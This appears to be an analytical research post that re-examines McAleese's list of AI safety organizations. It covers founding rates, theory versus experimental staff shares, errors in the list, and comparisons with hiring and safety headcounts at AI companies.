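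The last column of the table shows how many of the 36 independent foundings from 2015 to 2024 would fall in each year if foundings had risen by a steady 45% a year, which is close to the best-fitting rate.

| Founded | All rows | Independent organizations | Steady growth of 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2014 | 5 | 2 | |
| 2015 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2016 | 5 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 2017 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2018 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
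| 2019 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 2020 | 3 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 2021 | 9 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 2022 | 15 | 8 | 5.4 |
| 2023 | 10 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 | 11.5 |
| 2025, to September | 5 | 4 | |
| Total | 70 | 42 | |

The two apparent waves in the full list mostly disappear when the entries are checked. Eight independent organizations opened in 2022 and eight in 2023. The full list shows a drop from 15 to 10 between those years, as one might expect after the collapse of FTX, but one of the 15 is a duplicate and six are university or student groups.

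Of the five foundings the list dates to 2016, only that of the Center for Human-Compatible AI happened that year. OpenAI opened in December 2015. Jacob Steinhardt and David Krueger, who later started university groups, were still doctoral students in 2016, and Owain Evans, who later founded Truthful AI, was working at the Future of Humanity Institute. The list also gives 2024 for Palisade Research, which started in 2023. With that date corrected, there were 8 independent foundings in 2022, 9 in 2023 and 10 in 2024.

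The remaining bumps are small enough to be due to chance. The largest is in 2022, when eight organizations opened, compared with the 5.4 expected under steady growth. If foundings occur at random around that average, eight or more will open in almost one year in five.

The new money around 2015, when universities and large donors entered the field, did not produce a burst of new organizations, although the usual histories also describe a wave then. McAleese puts AI Impacts and the Center on Long-Term Risk (formerly the Foundational Research Institute) in a separate list of non-technical organizations, and leaves out Ought and the Median Group. Adding all four to the main list and dropping Truthful AI gives seven foundings between 2013 and 2019, or one a year.

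Yearly totals can't establish a wave on their own, because organizations that open close together form one only if they share causes, funders or agendas. The interpretability organizations founded in 2024 are the list's one good candidate for a wave with a shared agenda. Six of the 11 independent organizations it dates to that year are in the interpretability category (Goodfire, Transluce, Guide Labs, Simplex, Tilde and Decode Research). Only Timaeus is among the 20 from 2021 through 2023, and none of the four from 2025 is. Six is a small number, and Goodfire employed about half of the group's 57 FTEs. The list also puts Conjecture, which studied how language models work, in a miscellaneous category. Still, the increase from one in 20 to six in 11 is hard to attribute to chance.

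### Theory and experiment in the staff figures

McAleese's categories also allow a rough test of whether research moved from mathematical theory to experiments. With the duplicate corrected, the list has 629 FTEs. Interpretability accounts for 122, evaluations for 100 and language model safety for 87, together about half the total. Agent foundations has 18 and ARC's theoretical work has 4, together 3.5% of the total. Ten of these 22 FTEs belong to MIRI, which had parted with its agent foundations team in 2024, so the count of active FTEs is 12 out of 604, or 2%.

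These categories understate theory somewhat, because each group is counted in only one. The Center for Human-Compatible AI is under reinforcement learning and Timaeus is under interpretability, although both rely heavily on mathematics. Counting all their staff under theory would raise it to 40 FTEs, which is still only about 6%.

Conference papers show the same pattern. A language model used titles and abstracts to classify every paper accepted by the three main machine learning conferences between 2019 and mid-2026. It labeled 2,328 as AI safety papers, including 657 on interpretability and 27 on agent foundations. This method undercounts groups such as MIRI, which released much of its work elsewhere and for some years kept most of it private.

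There is therefore strong evidence that experiments dominated the field by 2025. Theoretical organizations also continued to open, including ARC in 2021, the small agent foundations group Dovetail Research in 2022, and Orthogonal in 2023, but experimental ones multiplied much faster.

The foundings of 2026 could raise theory's share of the field considerably. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff by mid-2028, and even 40 would be more than three times the 12 active theorists on McAleese's list. Theory's share would rise from 2% to between 8% and 14% if every other group stayed the same size, or to between 5% and 9% if the whole field kept growing by 21% a year, reaching about 1,020 FTEs by then. These percentages overstate theory's share, because they count all of Resolution's staff, many of whom will run experiments. MAISI's 30 visiting mathematicians would add perhaps 10 to 15 FTEs, since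 each stays for only a semester.

### What is wrong with the list

Apart Research appears twice in the original version, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. When a reader pointed this out, McAleese called it a mistake and replaced both figures with a single estimate of 30. The original version also gave a total of 645, but its rows add up to 649.

McAleese marks only three groups as closed: MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and a research group at New York University. MIRI had mostly left technical research but had not closed, and it also appears in the non-technical list. More seriously, most organizations that quietly failed or changed their purpose are missing. Older organizations have had more time to fail or change, so these omissions make growth look steeper than it was.

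The list also leaves out very new organizations. Of the seven technical groups in Catalyze Impact's first incubation program, which ended in early 2025, it includes only Luthien. One reader thought the curve was already flattening into an S shape. McAleese replied that the data stopped in September, so the year was incomplete. That explains only part of the drop, since five foundings in nine months is a rate of about seven a year, compared with 15 in 2024. The delay before outsiders notice a new group probably explains more.

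McAleese found many of the organizations with Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web, and then visited their websites. The staff numbers are guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI wrote that the center had about 18 full-time-equivalent technical staff, while the list gives 10. The researcher also noted that many Chinese groups were missing and argued that the list counts people who work at AI safety organizations, a much smaller group than everyone who works on AI safety, and McAleese agreed.

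The conference papers support this criticism. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to a known safety organization, training program or funder. In 2026, only about 150 of 954 were. Most of the recent growth in published safety research has come from people without such links, whose work would not show up in a list of organizations.

The staff growth rate has a separate problem, because McAleese's model assumes each organization has had its 2025 headcount every year since its founding. This gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year the company began, and the whole field 56 in 2015. A reader who remembered 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were doing this kind of research then, and McAleese agreed that the model's figure was too high. If the field grew from 30 people in 2015 to 604 in 2025, it grew by about 35% a year, compared with the published 21%.

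### Earlier and later counts

In 2022 McAleese estimated that about 300 FTEs worked on technical AI safety and 100 on policy and other non-technical work. By 2025 the figures were about 600 and 500, and the technical figure had grown by about 26% a year. McAleese's earlier model had predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% fewer than the 604 on the new list.

Some of this growth came from a more thorough search. The 2022 estimate listed about 20 technical organizations, while the 2025 list has 25 that started before 2022. The 2022 estimate also included about 80 people who belonged to none of the listed organizations, while the 2025 estimate leaves out nearly all such people. The first difference exaggerates the growth and the second understates it, and nobody can tell which effect is larger without recounting 2022 by the newer method.

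Another reader noticed that the 2025 analysis had raised the figures for earlier years. If future revisions followed the same pattern, the true 2025 total would be 50% to 100% higher than the published one, which would put the technical field at roughly 900 to 1,200 FTEs. McAleese attributed the higher early figures to a longer list and the simpler assumption about staff sizes. The staff-size assumption clearly explains the higher figures around 2015, but it doesn't show that the 2025 list is complete.

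MATS paid for a more thorough census in spring 2026, covering every organization's staff and spending, and planned to publish the results later that year. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), by the contractor who did the counting, describes the difficulties. The investor Nick Fitz held senior positions at four organizations, so adding up their team pages would count him four times. Many websites seemed to have been made by one person over a weekend and then abandoned. Other organizations spend only part of their effort on AI. Non-Trivial, which supports young researchers in several fields, devotes an estimated 10% to 25% of its effort to AI, so there is no obvious way to count its staff.

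### Compared with the companies

AI companies have hired much faster than the organizations on McAleese's list. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, or 78% a year. The Information reported that Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and 300 at the end. By February 2026 it had about 2,000 (Olson, 2026, *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*), a 24-fold increase from the start of 2023. At 21% a year, safety groups would need almost 17 years to increase their staff as much.

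Total headcount exaggerates the growth in research, since companies also hire people to sell their products. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs rose within a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. But sales cannot explain most of the difference, because even if salespeople had gone from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's entire staff, the rest of the company would have grown about 20-fold. Many of the others are engineers, lawyers or managers, so the number of researchers is uncertain.

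One reader of McAleese's analysis estimated that research on making AI more capable was growing by 30% to 40% a year across the industry. If safety research grew by 21% a year, the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers would double in about six years. But if safety staff grew by about 35% a year from a smaller starting number, the two fields grew at about the same rate. So whether safety research is falling behind in numbers depends heavily on the estimate of how many people worked on it in 2015.

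Companies also employ safety researchers, and estimates of how many differ widely. McAleese counted 90 FTEs at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) compares investment in safety roles to "a rounding error" beside the money spent on more powerful systems. Olson counted about 373 safety staff at four companies, 3.4% of their employees, according to a summary by Mentat. Two or three were at xAI and about 200 were at OpenAI, where McAleese had counted 15. Hiring between the two counts cannot plausibly explain a gap this large. Olson probably included people who deal with everyday misuse of products, while McAleese tried to count only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability.

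The 40 independent organizations that McAleese lists as active had about 341 FTEs. He counts almost four times as many safety researchers at the independent organizations as at the companies, but Olson counts slightly fewer at the independent organizations than at the companies.
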